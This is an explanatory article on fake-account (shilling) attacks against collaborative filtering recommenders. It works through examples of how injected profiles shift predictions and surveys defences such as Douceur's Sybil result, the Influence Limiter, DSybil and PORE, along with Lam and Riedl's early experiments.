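# Fake-user injection attacks on collaborative filtering and how platforms detect them

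## How collaborative filtering works and what a fake account does to it

Collaborative filtering is a family of methods for recommending things to people based on the recorded behaviour of other people. The methods need only a record of who rated, bought or clicked on what, not descriptions of the items. They rely on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will mostly keep agreeing. Amazon's book recommendations and Netflix's film recommendations are the standard examples.

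Anyone who can open an account can add to that record, so one person with many accounts can change what strangers see. Researchers call this shilling or profile injection. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, pointed to the same motive in earlier cases. Sony Pictures admitted in June 2001 that it had promoted films with quotes from invented critics, and eBay members bought good feedback from one another. Neither case involved a collaborative filter, but a seller willing to do such things would have an obvious reason to manipulate one.

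### The user-item table

The record is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty. Many attack experiments use ratings released by MovieLens, a film site run by a research group at the University of Minnesota. One popular release holds 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people, which fills about 6% of the cells.

Some tables hold explicit ratings, such as one to five stars. Others hold implicit feedback, such as purchases, clicks and viewing time. Hu, Koren and Volinsky stressed in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that a service collecting implicit feedback gets little evidence of what people dislike. Someone who never bought a book may hate it or may never have heard of it. Recent attack papers often use implicit feedback because it is common in practice. For example, *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) uses a table of ones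 and zeros, where a one records an interaction and a zero means "unknown". The attacker's accounts are extra rows at the bottom.

A fake account can give a rival's product one star if the table holds star ratings. If the table holds ones and zeros, the account can't vote against anything, so an attacker who wants to lower an item's ranking has to promote the items that compete with it.

### Prediction from nearest neighbours

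Koren and Bell, in a handbook chapter on collaborative filtering, divide the field into neighbourhood methods and latent factor models. The classic neighbourhood method is user-based. To predict how user $u$ would rate item $i$, it finds the people most similar to $u$ who have rated $i$, and averages their opinions:

$$p_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_{v} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i} - \bar r_v)}{\sum_{v} |w_{u,v}|}$$

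Here $\bar r_u$ is the user's own mean rating, $r_{v,i} - \bar r_v$ is how far neighbour $v$ rated the item above or below that neighbour's mean, and $w_{u,v}$ is the similarity between the two people. Working with deviations from the mean corrects for the fact that some people give five stars to everything. The similarity is usually a Pearson correlation over the items both people have rated:

$$w_{u,v} = \frac{\sum_i (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)^2}}$$

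The similarity score between two users runs from −1 (opposite tastes) to 1 (the same tastes). Lam and Riedl used the 20 nearest neighbours and ignored anyone with a similarity below 0.1.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Ana has seen films A to D and wants to know about film T.

| | A | B | C | D | T | Mean | Similarity to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | ? | 3.0 | |
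| Ben | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.90 |
| Cy | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| Fake account | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.8 | 0.96 |

Without the fake account, Ana's neighbours are Ben and Cy. Both rated T two points below their own mean, so the weighted average of their deviations is −2 and Ana's predicted rating is 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0. The service would not show her the film.

Now the attacker adds one account. It rated T 1.2 points above its own mean, and the prediction becomes

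$$3.0 + \frac{0.90(-2) + 0.77(-2) + 0.96(1.2)}{0.90+0.77+0.96} \approx 2.2$$

More copies of the same account push the number further, and the effect depends on how many neighbours the service counts.

| Fake accounts | Prediction, all neighbours count | Prediction, three nearest count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

In the bottom right cell the fakes have displaced Ben and Cy altogether. Ana's prediction now comes entirely from the attacker.

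The fake account gives films A to D the same ratings as Ben, but it is more similar to Ana than Ben is because each person's mean is taken over all their ratings. The 5 for T raises the fake account's mean to 3.8, so its 2 for C and 3 for D both count as dislikes, and Ana dislikes both films. The higher mean also limits the attack. A 5 is only 1.2 points above 3.8, so no number of these accounts can raise Ana's predicted rating for T above 4.2.

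Real attacks can work with a far smaller share of fakes than the example's three fakes to three genuine users, because only people who have rated T can be neighbours for T. *DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues) points out that perhaps 1% or 0.1% of honest users vote on any given item, so a fairly small group of fakes can outvote them. Lam and Riedl's data had 7,463 users, and one of the films they attacked had 17 ratings. Their smallest attack used 25 accounts, about 0.3% of the user base but a clear majority of that film's raters.

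Counting more neighbours makes displacement harder, so a reviewer suggested it to Lam and Riedl as a defence. They reran some of their experiments with 500 neighbours instead of 20. The differences were very small, and the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to manipulate overall.

An item-based variant compares columns instead of rows. It predicts Ana's rating of T from her ratings of the films whose columns are most similar to T's. A fake account can make T's column more similar to the columns of films she loves, though it can't change her ratings.

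### Prediction from embeddings

Matrix factorisation, the best-known latent factor model, does without neighbours. It gives every user $u$ a short list of numbers $p_u$ and every item $i$ a list $q_i$ of the same length. These lists are called embeddings, and the predicted score is their inner product:

$$\hat r_{u,i} = p_u \cdot q_i = p_{u,1}q_{i,1} + p_{u,2}q_{i,2} + \dots + p_{u,f}q_{i,f}$$

A training procedure adjusts the numbers until the products match the known ratings as closely as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps the numbers small. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) explain that a position in the list may measure something recognisable, such as how quirky a film is, or something no person could interpret. They also report that the approach beat nearest-neighbour methods in the Netflix Prize, a public contest to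 predict film ratings.

A fake account affects this kind of model during training, by moving the target's embedding. In a simplified example, each embedding is a single number, and a user's predicted score for an item is 3, the midpoint of the rating scale, plus the product of their embeddings. The users' embeddings stay fixed, and there is no regularization penalty. Ana, Ben and Cy each have an embedding of 1. Ben and Cy rated the target, T, two points below the midpoint, so the best-fitting embedding for T is −2, and Ana's predicted score for T is 3 + 1 × (−2) = 1.0. Three fake accounts, also with embedding 1, then rate T two points above the midpoint. The best fit becomes the average of −2, −2, 2, 2 and 2, which is 0.4, and Ana's score rises to 3.4.

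In the neighbour method, a fake account affects only the users it resembles, whereas here everyone's score for T depends on T's embedding. For a user with the opposite taste (embedding −1), the attack lowers T's score from 5.0 to 2.6. The same fake accounts raised the film's score for Ana, so attackers and the people who evaluate attacks have to consider which users an attack reaches.

### The anatomy of a fake profile

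A push attack raises an item's standing, and a nuke attack lowers it. The fake rows have the same general structure in both. *Understanding Shilling Attacks and Their Detection Traits* (Sundar, Li and colleagues, 2020) divides each row into four sets of items.

The target item gets the highest rating in a push attack and the lowest in a nuke attack. The attacker chooses selected items to make the account resemble the people it should influence. In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues give the example of an author pushing a children's fantasy book, who would want her fake accounts to rate Harry Potter highly. Filler items, typically chosen at random, make the account look like an ordinary user's. The remaining items are unrated, as most items are for most people. In Ana's example, T is the target, A to D are filler,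 and there are no selected items. The named attack types (random, average, bandwagon and so on) differ mainly in how they fill the selected and filler slots.

Filler also affects how much influence a fake account has. Lam and Riedl's recommender, like practical systems, reduced the similarity between two users who had few ratings in common, so a fake with a handful of ratings barely affected the recommendations. They therefore had each fake rate every film on the site, though they conceded that an operator could easily spot such accounts. In a small trial, by contrast, Sundar and colleagues held the number of fakes at 3% of users, filled the profiles with random ratings, and found that the target reached fewer people as the profiles got longer. They explained that a long fake profile resembles real users less. The most effective amount of filler seems to depend on the algorithm and on how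 good the ratings are.

### Measuring an attack

In *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, by Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, attack size is the number of fake accounts as a percentage of genuine accounts. For their table of roughly 1,000 users, a 1% attack means ten fake accounts. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) instead sets the number of fake accounts at 10%, 15% or 20% of the ratings the target already has. For a film with 100 ratings, ten fake accounts would therefore be a 10% attack under this definition, but a 1% attack under the first. Percentages from different papers can be compared directly only if they use the same definition.

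Prediction shift measures the effect on ratings. It is the change in the target's predicted rating, averaged over users:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} (p'_{u,i} - p_{u,i})$$

where $p$ is the prediction before the attack and $p'$ the one after. For Ana alone, with three fakes and all neighbours counting, the shift is 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 points.

Two points on a five-point scale sounds decisive, but it may change nothing Ana sees. If her list has room for one film and some other film she hasn't seen has a prediction of 3.5, T still doesn't appear. Mobasher and colleagues raise this problem, and their remedy is the hit ratio:

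$$\text{HitRatio}_i = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} H_{u,i}$$

where $H_{u,i}$ is 1 if item $i$ is on user $u$'s list of the top K recommendations and 0 if it isn't. With only the three nearest neighbours counting, Ana's prediction for T is 4.2, the film takes the slot, and the attack scores a hit. Lam and Riedl had usage data to support judging attacks by lists. In 137,991 recommendation searches on MovieLens, half the users stopped within the first 40 films, so what happens to the 500th film is of little interest to an attacker.

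Implicit feedback has no star ratings for an attack to shift, so the hit ratio is the natural measure for most recent work. Its definition varies slightly in which users are counted. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) counts only users who have not yet interacted with the target, while *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) counts hits among genuine users held out for testing.

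### "Sybil" and "shilling"

A shill is someone who poses as a satisfied customer, and Lam and Riedl used the word for fake users whose opinions mislead real ones. "Sybil" comes from computer security, where Douceur's 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks, *The Sybil Attack*, applied it to "the forging of multiple identities" by one party. A colleague, Brian Zill, suggested the name, after a woman in a book who was diagnosed with multiple personalities.

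"Shilling" describes what the accounts are for, and "Sybil" describes who controls them. A recommender attack usually involves both, but the terms differ slightly, even though by 2008 Resnick and Sami were writing of "sybil or shilling attacks" in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* as if they were interchangeable. A real customer who takes a bribe for a good review is a shill with a single identity, although Yu and colleagues also count bribed and stolen accounts as Sybils. *Collaborative Filtering Under a Sybil Attack* studies Sybil accounts that promote nothing. They imitate a person's known tastes and then use the recommendations they receive to infer what else that person likes.

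### What the attacker knows

The same number of fake accounts can have a large effect or none, depending on what the attacker knows, and Ana's table shows how much the effect varies.

Suppose the attacker knows only the typical rating on the site, which is 3. Accounts that give A to D a 3 and T a 5 have zero similarity to Ana, so they don't become her neighbours, and her predicted rating for T stays at 1.0.

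Suppose instead the site displays each film's average rating. For A to D, the averages across Ana, Ben and Cy are 4.7, 4.3, 1.7 and 2.7. These round to 5, 4, 2 and 3, the same ratings as the fake profile in the table, so the attacker needed no private data to bring Ana's predicted rating to 4.2. Averages work especially well in this example because the three people have similar tastes, but they are easy to obtain. Lam and Riedl noted that MovieLens gave out its averages and that the Internet Movie Database published its own.

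An attacker who can read the full table can copy Ana's row and add a 5 for T. Three such accounts each have a similarity of 0.97 to Ana and bring her predicted rating to 4.6. Mobasher and colleagues consider attacks built from copied profiles the least practical, because the attacker has to learn so much. Researchers disagree on how often an attacker could see that much data. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) assumes that ratings are generally visible to every user of a site. *Spattack* (2025) calls access to complete histories often unrealistic, because the data is sparse, scattered or private. Both can be right, because star ratings on review sites are often public, while purchase and click logs almost never are. Some experiments avoid the question by giving the attacker a fixed share of the data.

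Papers call an attack "black-box" when the attacker cannot see the algorithm or its parameters, even if the attacker has every rating in the table, as in Lin and colleagues' setting. *IndirectAD* (2025) assumes the attacker has neither the algorithm nor the complete data. At the other extreme, the attacker has the model. In Ana's case, that means knowing that the service counts three neighbours, so a fourth account would be wasted. With a factorisation model, it means having the embeddings and being able to calculate which fake ratings would move T's embedding furthest. An outsider is unlikely to get the embeddings from an ordinary website, but federated training, which keeps ratings on users' own devices, commonly sends the item embeddings to every participant.

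## What theory says about limiting fake accounts

The attack on Ana's recommendations needed several accounts, so the obvious defence is to allow each person only one. Douceur proved in 2002 that computers on a network can't enforce that rule among themselves except under conditions that no large system meets. Later theorists mostly assumed that fake accounts would get in and asked how much harm a given number of them can do.

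### One person, one account

Douceur's model favours the defender, because every message arrives and nobody can break the cryptography. Even so, a participant can learn whether two identities belong to different people in only three ways: by asking a trusted agency, by testing the identities directly, or by relying on identities it has already accepted.

A direct test of whether two accounts belong to different people must require something two people could do and one couldn't, such as solving two computing puzzles within a minute. The puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with ten times that machine's power can pass as ten people. All accounts must also be tested at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same machine and create unlimited accounts.

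Vouching has similar problems. If the system admits anyone with ten vouchers, an attacker who already holds ten identities can vouch for any number of new ones. If 100 honest participants run their tests at different times, even an attacker with one ordinary machine can show a different identity to each group of ten and get all ten identities admitted.

Without a central authority to verify identities, a system could rule out fake accounts only if participants had nearly equal resources, all identities were tested at the same time, and each newcomer was vouched for by more participants than there are dishonest ones. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic at scale.

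The operator of a shopping or film site could act as the trusted agency, but that helps only if it can tie accounts to people. Yu and colleagues explain why this is hard. Checking passports or credit cards raises privacy concerns and scares users away. Text-message codes don't work well against an attacker with cheap phone numbers, and attackers can get visitors to their own sites to solve picture puzzles for them. A sign-up fee would drive away the people whose ratings the site needs. In practice, such checks don't cap the number of fake accounts but do give them a price, which researchers have measured in underground markets.

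Earlier puzzle defences made honest participants use computing power in proportion to the amount the attacker used. *Peace Through Superior Puzzling* presents a defence in which honest participants use computing power at a rate that grows as $\sqrt{TJ} + J$, where $T$ is the rate at which the attacker uses it and $J$ is the rate at which honest participants join. If $T$ is 10,000 and $J$ is 100, the honest participants' rate is 1,100, ignoring constant factors. The attacker uses more computing power than the honest participants, but can still obtain identities.

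### Which prediction methods hold up

Once fake accounts are in the table, their effect depends on the prediction method. O'Mahony, Hurley, Kushmerick and Silvestre, building on a 2002 paper by Kushmerick, distinguished accuracy from stability in *Collaborative Recommendation: A Robustness Analysis* (2004). Accuracy is how close predictions are to what users really think, and stability is how little predictions move when someone injects ratings. For example, the attack that raised Ana's predicted rating for film T from 1.0 to 4.2 exploited poor stability, but it also made the prediction more accurate if Ana would have loved the film.

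Van Roy and Yan (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, compared families of methods. They found nearest-neighbour methods highly susceptible to manipulation, and "linear" and "asymptotically linear" methods relatively robust. Roughly, a linear method learns a probability for every possible set of ratings, and its model of mixed data is the weighted average of the models it would learn from each part. If a share $\rho$ of the profiles are fake, then for any person's set of ratings $x$

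$$P_{\text{mixed}}(x) = (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{genuine}}(x) + \rho\,P_{\text{fake}}(x) \;\ge\; (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{genuine}}(x)$$

With 10% fakes, the mixed model gives Ana's actual ratings at least 0.9 times the probability that the genuine data alone would give them. That factor covers all her ratings together, so if she has rated 50 films, the average reduction is at most about 0.2% per film. The fakes can still mislead her badly about one film, but only if they predicted her other ratings better than the genuine data did.

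Nearest-neighbour methods have no such limit, because a few fakes can take the place of all of Ana's genuine neighbours.

### Making accounts earn their influence

The Influence Limiter, which Resnick and Sami published in 2007, applies the same principle account by account: an account can mislead Ana only as much as it has already helped her. Resnick and Sami borrowed the idea from prediction markets, where traders win or lose money according to whether their trades moved the price towards the truth. Their system can sit on top of an existing recommender and works separately for each person who receives recommendations. For Ana, it does the following:

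1. When an account rates a film, the system records how far the rating would move Ana's prediction.
2. It cuts that movement down to the account's current allowance.
3. If Ana later rates the film, the system checks whether the movement brought the prediction closer to her rating. The allowance grows by the improvement or shrinks by the damage.

In a simplified version, error is the difference in stars between the prediction and Ana's rating, and each account starts with an allowance of 0.1 stars. The attacker's account first gives honest ratings, then promotes T, which Ana dislikes.

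| Film | Prediction before | Account's rating | Allowance | Prediction after | Ana's rating | New allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 5 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Second | 3.0 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Third | 3.0 | 5 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| T | 1.0 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.0 |

The account improved Ana's predictions by 0.7 stars in total and then worsened them by 0.8. Its net damage of 0.1 stars equals its starting allowance, so it has no influence left.

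An attacker can open new accounts, each with its own allowance. Twenty of them could raise T's prediction from 1.0 to 3.0, so the guarantee holds only up to a maximum number of accounts. Resnick and Sami call a system $(n, c)$-robust if an attacker with at most $n$ accounts can't do more than $c$ of net damage, summed over all items. The limiter achieves this by giving each account a starting allowance of $c/n$. Resnick and Sami assume nothing about how many raters are honest, and make only mild technical assumptions about the attacker's strategy.

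Genuine newcomers also start with the small allowance, so the system discards some of their good advice. Suppose the operator wants to keep total damage at 2.0 stars against 1,000 accounts instead of twenty. The starting allowance falls from 0.1 to 0.002, and a newcomer whose advice is always right needs nine films instead of three to reach an allowance of 0.8. The wait only triples although the number of accounts grows fiftyfold. Resnick and Sami proved that, in general, the total information the limiter discards from a genuine rater grows at most like $\log(n/c)$, where $n$ is the number of accounts and $c$ is the limit on total damage.

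In 2008 they proved that any $(n, c)$-robust system, whatever its design, must in the worst case discard information at least on the order of $\log(n/c)$ from each genuine rater. The proof uses attackers who rate at random. Some of them will be lucky at first, and nobody can reliably tell a lucky guesser from a well-informed rater until both have rated many items. A system that limits the guessers' influence must therefore limit informed newcomers' influence too. The loss grows without limit as $n$ does, so no useful recommender can resist an unlimited number of fake accounts.

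The guarantee limits only net damage. A publisher might supply accurate ratings of a hundred other books in return for one successful push of its own book, and the limiter allows this because readers are still better off on balance. Resnick and Sami also count only the immediate change in a prediction, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who plants ratings now to distort how the recommender treats later ones. They considered this a serious gap because collaborative filtering algorithms are well known and an attacker can work out their later behaviour.

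### Trust that grows only when it is needed

Yu and colleagues criticised schemes that give the most credit to early voters. An attacker who can guess which items will become popular can have all its accounts vote for them first. The accounts then gain influence because their votes look helpful, even though they recommend items people would soon have found anyway. Yu and colleagues designed their own system, DSybil, for services where each item is either good or bad for a given user and every vote is a recommendation. Their main example was Digg, a site where people voted for news stories.

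DSybil keeps a trust score for every voter, separately for each user, starting at zero. With a threshold of 1 and the settings that Yu and colleagues chose, it goes through these steps for a user called Alice:

1. It adds up Alice's trust in the people who voted for each story. A story with a total of at least 1 is "overwhelming".
2. It recommends any overwhelming story. If there are none, it picks a story at random.
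3. If Alice finds the story bad, DSybil halves her trust in everyone who voted for it.
4. If she likes a story that was not overwhelming, DSybil divides 0.5 of trust among its voters who had none, and then doubles the trust of all its voters.
5. If she likes an overwhelming story, nothing changes.

The last rule keeps voters from gaining trust when Alice was already getting enough help to find a story, because one more vote for it didn't help her. Yu and colleagues show that if trust also rose in these cases, the number of bad recommendations could grow in proportion to the number of fake voters. However, the rule lets fake accounts keep honest voters from gaining trust by voting for good stories to make them overwhelming. Yu and colleagues call this a choking attack.

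The guarantee relies on some honest people, called guides, who share Alice's taste. The *dimension* $D$ is the smallest number of guides who between them voted for a given fraction $f$ of the good stories. If at least a fraction $p$ of the stories on offer are good, at most $M$ fake accounts vote for any one story, and at most $W$ honest people do, then the expected number of bad stories Alice reads is at most

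$$\frac{1+2p}{p f}\; D\, \lceil \log_2 4(W+M) \rceil$$

The logarithm comes from the doubling. When a million fakes join a guide in voting for a good story, the guide's share of the 0.5 is tiny, but a score that doubles each time grows a millionfold in about twenty steps. After that, the guide's vote alone is enough to make a story overwhelming. The fakes can gain trust too, but they lose at least half a point of it for each bad story they push over the threshold.

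Yu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee fewer bad recommendations than a constant multiple of $D \log M$, so DSybil is optimal up to a constant factor. If half the stories are good, five guides cover all the good ones and ten billion fakes vote on each story, their lower bound is about 80 bad stories, while DSybil guarantees at most about 720.

To see how large $D$ is in practice, DSybil's designers collected a year of Digg data, covering 496,622 users, 36,103 stories and 44.7 million votes. They assumed that 1% of users share Alice's taste and found that fewer than five of these users had together voted for 60% of the stories. If everyone had voted equally often, it would have taken about 240 users to cover that many. DSybil depends on a few people voting far more than the rest, but removing the 100 heaviest voters barely changed the result.

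With these figures, and Alice reading 20 stories a day, the bound on the share of bad stories is below 6% when 1,000 fakes vote on each story and about 12% when ten billion do, because the logarithm in the bound only rises from 17 to 36. With ten billion fakes, the bound drops to about 6% if Alice has used DSybil for a day before the attack starts, and to about 4% if she has used it for a month. An average story had 1,239 honest votes, of which about 12 came from guides.

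These percentages are upper limits calculated from a formula, not results of attacks on Digg. The data also lacked two things the formula needs. It didn't record which users share a taste, so Yu and colleagues picked guides at random. It also had no bad stories, so they added 100 invented ones for every 100 real ones, which means Alice would have gotten 50% bad stories by picking blindly. They also ran a few specific attacks on a working implementation, and the losses stayed below the calculated limits.

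DSybil's claimed resistance to an unlimited number of fake accounts over time is compatible with Resnick and Sami's impossibility result because the two rest on different assumptions. DSybil caps the number of fakes voting on any one item, assumes that there are heavy voters who share the user's taste, and lets the loss grow with the logarithm of the cap. Resnick and Sami assume nothing about the honest raters and hold the damage fixed.

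The cap comes from computing puzzles, which Douceur found inadequate. Once any item has more than, say, a billion votes, DSybil requires every voter to solve a one-minute puzzle each week. Because the puzzles recur, an attacker can't build up accounts by solving them slowly over time. A powerful attacker can still run far more accounts than an ordinary person, as Douceur proved, but multiplying the number of fakes by a hundred adds only about seven to the logarithm. Yu and colleagues estimate that casting ten billion votes on a story would take a network of about a million hijacked computers.

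### New users and missing feedback

Both schemes ignore genuine people until they have proved themselves, and both need to hear afterwards whether the advice was good.

Resnick and Sami answer the first complaint with their two bounds. The total information lost from each rater is fixed, however many items that person rates, and no equally robust system could avoid a loss of that order. Yu and colleagues point out that DSybil has no trial period, so a newcomer's first useful vote can earn trust. They also calculate that having honest people vote more helps much more than having more honest people. The loss halves if each honest person casts twice as many votes over their lifetime, while doubling the number of honest people only subtracts a constant from the logarithm in the loss. Ignoring a casual newcomer therefore does Alice little harm, as long as some heavy voters share her taste. Yu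 and colleagues accept that no recommender can do much for someone with very unusual tastes, who may have no such voters.

The person receiving the advice may also be new, and the DSybil paper's answer to this problem is less convincing. It argues that if people use DSybil for a year on average and an attack starts on a random day, 99.7% of users will already have had a day of protection. That fits a sudden attack, but if sellers pay for fake ratings all year round, new users won't have a first day without attacks.

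Yu and colleagues reply that Alice doesn't have to publish a vote to give feedback. She can tell the system privately, or it can estimate her opinion from how long she spends reading a story. That works for somebody who reads 20 stories a day. But someone who buys a book a month gives only twelve verdicts a year, and under the heaviest attack a guide may need up to 36 doublings to become influential, each of which takes a verdict from Alice. Yu and colleagues also say that DSybil doesn't yet suit Netflix or Amazon, because those services need finer ratings than good or bad. People also choose what to rate, so the verdicts a system receives are a biased sample, which Resnick and Sami list as an open problem.

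### Guarantees from voting among submodels

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how to make any recommender provably robust to fake accounts, without needing a history for each account or any feedback. A system is $(e, r)$-provably robust for a user if at least $r$ of a chosen set of items stay in that user's top-$N$ list whatever $e$ fake accounts do. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every rating and parameter, and each fake account rates every item.

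PORE trains many small recommenders, each on a random sample of $s$ users. Each recommender votes for items to recommend to the users in its sample, and the items with the most votes make up the final list. A fake account can influence only the recommenders whose samples contain it. To calculate the guarantee, Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker completely controls every one of those recommenders, and check which items would still have enough votes.

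Their default settings for the smaller MovieLens table, which has 943 users, are samples of 200 users, one vote per small recommender and a final list of ten films. Adding one fake account leaves 79% of the samples free of fakes, and adding ten leaves only 9%. With these settings, the theorem's guarantee has an upper limit that applies to any ratings data.

| Fake accounts | Samples with no fake | Most films out of ten that PORE can guarantee |
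|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 8 |
| 3 | 49% | 5 |
| 5 | 30% | 3 |
| 10 | 9% | 1 |
| 11 | 7% | 0 |

Real guarantees are lower, because the ceiling assumes that the votes split evenly among exactly the films in question. Ten accounts is an attack size of just over 1%. With smaller samples of 50 people each, the ceiling reaches zero at about 45 fakes instead of 11. But a recommender trained on 50 people has less data to learn from, and Jia and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy without an attack and robustness under one.

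At moderate sample sizes, voting barely affects accuracy. In a test with samples of 300 people and no attack, 33.3% of the films PORE recommended appeared among the user's held-out ratings, against 33.1% for a single recommender trained on everyone. Voting takes far more computing, however. PORE trained 100,000 recommenders for those 943 people because it has to estimate how the votes would split over all possible samples. The procedure keeps the chance that any user's guarantee is wrong to at most 0.1%.

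Two limitations matter more for shilling. Jia and colleagues calculate the guarantee from a table that they assume contains no fake accounts, and an operator under attack doesn't have such a table. The guarantee also covers only attacks that aim to make recommendations worse overall. Even if eight of Ana's ten films stay in place, an attacker could still put T in one of the other two slots. A useful guarantee against push attacks would limit how many genuine users see the target item, which Jia and colleagues leave to future work. They expect that capping how many items an account may rate would give tighter results.

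Some later theory proves something weaker than a guaranteed minimum. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) studies training that deliberately disturbs the embeddings so that the model learns to tolerate such changes. It proves, in a simplified model, that after the same initial training, the next round leaves less recommendation error with these disturbances than without them. It also extends the analysis to injected fake users whose embeddings stay within a fixed size. The result supports training with disturbances, but an operator can't use it to work out how many good recommendations would survive fifty fake accounts.

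Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness is not ready for real use across machine learning. Practitioners have no clear criteria for comparing certificates, and the word "guaranteed" may lead people to rely on them for protection they don't provide. A shop owner could misread PORE's certificate in this way, since it doesn't protect against a seller promoting one product.

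## Early experiments with hand-written fake profiles

Between 2002 and 2007, before most of the proofs above, researchers in Dublin, Minneapolis and Chicago ran simple experiments. They wrote recipes for fake profiles by hand, added the profiles to a copy of a film site's ratings, and measured how the recommendations changed. The names they gave these attacks are still in use.

### The incidents behind the research

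Sony named its invented critic David Manning and presented him as a reviewer for *The Ridgefield Press*, a small Connecticut weekly. ABC News' *Movie Notes* (2001) reported that the newspaper had no film critic and didn't know its name was appearing in the advertisements. The state's attorney general opened an investigation. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Phony critics*, Sony later had to pay $1.5 million to settle a class action over the fake praise.

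Lam and Riedl also noted that Amazon had found abuse of its recommenders at least twice. A prank in December 2002 suggests what such abuse looked like. Christianity Today's *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out* reported that Amazon's page for a book by the broadcaster Pat Robertson had listed a sex manual for gay men among the items its visitors also shopped for. Amazon deleted the list, and a spokeswoman said an investigation had ruled out that hundreds of customers had looked at both books. The motive seems to have been mockery rather than sales. Still, the prank comes closest of these incidents to an attack on a collaborative filter, because Amazon presented the list as a record of what shoppers did.

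Other Amazon features published recommendations written by customers, and some companies used them openly. Dash's *Amazon list shilling* (2002) described a manager at the company Viking who had made over a thousand shopping guides and almost as many product lists, so that Viking products came up in almost any search related to computer memory. Dash thought this broke none of Amazon's rules. Lam and Riedl's *Privacy, Shilling, and The Value of Information in Recommender Systems* mentions book authors who, less openly, had reviewed their own books on the site, where most reviewers used pseudonyms. Amazon later added a label for reviewers who gave their real names.

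A long-time user of MovieLens, the site Lam and Riedl's group ran, was convinced that people often shilled new films there. Lam and Riedl looked hard for signs of this in the ratings and found none.

### The first attack paper

In *Promoting Recommendations*, O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002) criticized earlier comparisons of collaborative filtering algorithms for leaving out robustness, which they described as an algorithm's ability to make good predictions from noisy data. They proposed evaluating robustness from a malicious user's point of view and tested several attack strategies. Their measure, Power of Attack, was the share of predictions for the target item that the attack failed to push all the way to the top or bottom of the rating scale.

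In a 2004 paper, O'Mahony, Hurley, Kushmerick and Silvestre built fake profiles by copying real users' profiles and adding a rating for the target item. These profiles worked for both push and nuke attacks and showed that user-based filtering was unstable, but the attacker needed the ratings table to make them. Lam and Riedl asked what an attacker could do with only public information, and whether other algorithms would be more resistant.

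### Lam and Riedl's 24 experiments

They tested four hypotheses:

1. Different algorithms respond differently to the same attack.
2. Attacks affect recommendation lists differently from predicted ratings.
3. An operator can't detect an attack with the usual accuracy measures.
4. The target item's existing ratings influence how well an attack works.

The experiments used about a million MovieLens ratings of 3,404 films. Lam and Riedl picked 22 target films, which had between 0 and 2,654 ratings each, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake accounts that rated all 22 either 5 to push them or 1 to nuke them. They compared two kinds of account, which differed in how they rated the other films. A RandomBot drew those ratings from a bell curve around 3.6, the average rating on the whole site, while an AverageBot drew them from a bell curve around each film's own average.

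Lam and Riedl ran each attack against a user-based and an item-based recommender. To measure the effect on recommendation lists, they counted how many of the 22 targets appeared, on average, among a user's top 40 films. The table gives their results for 100 fake accounts, an attack size of 1.3%. A positive prediction shift means predicted ratings moved the way the attacker wanted.

| Recommender | Attack | Prediction shift (stars) | Change in targets on top-40 lists | Rise in average error (stars) |
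|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Push, RandomBot | 0.83 | +1,649% | 0.009 |
| User-based | Push, AverageBot | 1.30 | +1,918% | 0.019 |
| Item-based | Push, RandomBot | 0.07 | +229% | 0.004 |
| Item-based | Push, AverageBot | 0.47 | +117% | 0.010 |
| User-based | Nuke, RandomBot | 0.76 | −32% | 0.010 |
| User-based | Nuke, AverageBot | 0.96 | −75% | 0.023 |
| Item-based | Nuke, RandomBot | −0.09 | +333% | 0.004 |
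| Item-based | Nuke, AverageBot | 0.36 | −71% | 0.014 |

Push attacks affected the user-based recommender much more than the item-based one. Before the attack, a user-based top-40 list contained an average of 0.57 target films. After the strongest push it contained about 11.5, more than a quarter of the list. The item-based lists started at 0.24 and never reached one target film per user under a push attack. Lam and Riedl therefore advised operators to prefer item-based filtering.

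Adding 25 AverageBots shifted the user-based recommender's predictions by 1.03 stars. Increasing the number to 100 added only another 0.27 stars.

Predicted ratings and appearances on recommendation lists usually moved in the same direction, but RandomBots barely changed the item-based predictions and still more than tripled the targets' appearances on lists. By the Power of Attack measure, the same attack had no effect because no prediction reached five stars. Lam and Riedl warned against using that measure on its own. They also couldn't explain why the RandomBot nuke attack made the item-based recommender show the targeted films more often, though in small examples they had seen an attack lower an item for some users while raising it for others.

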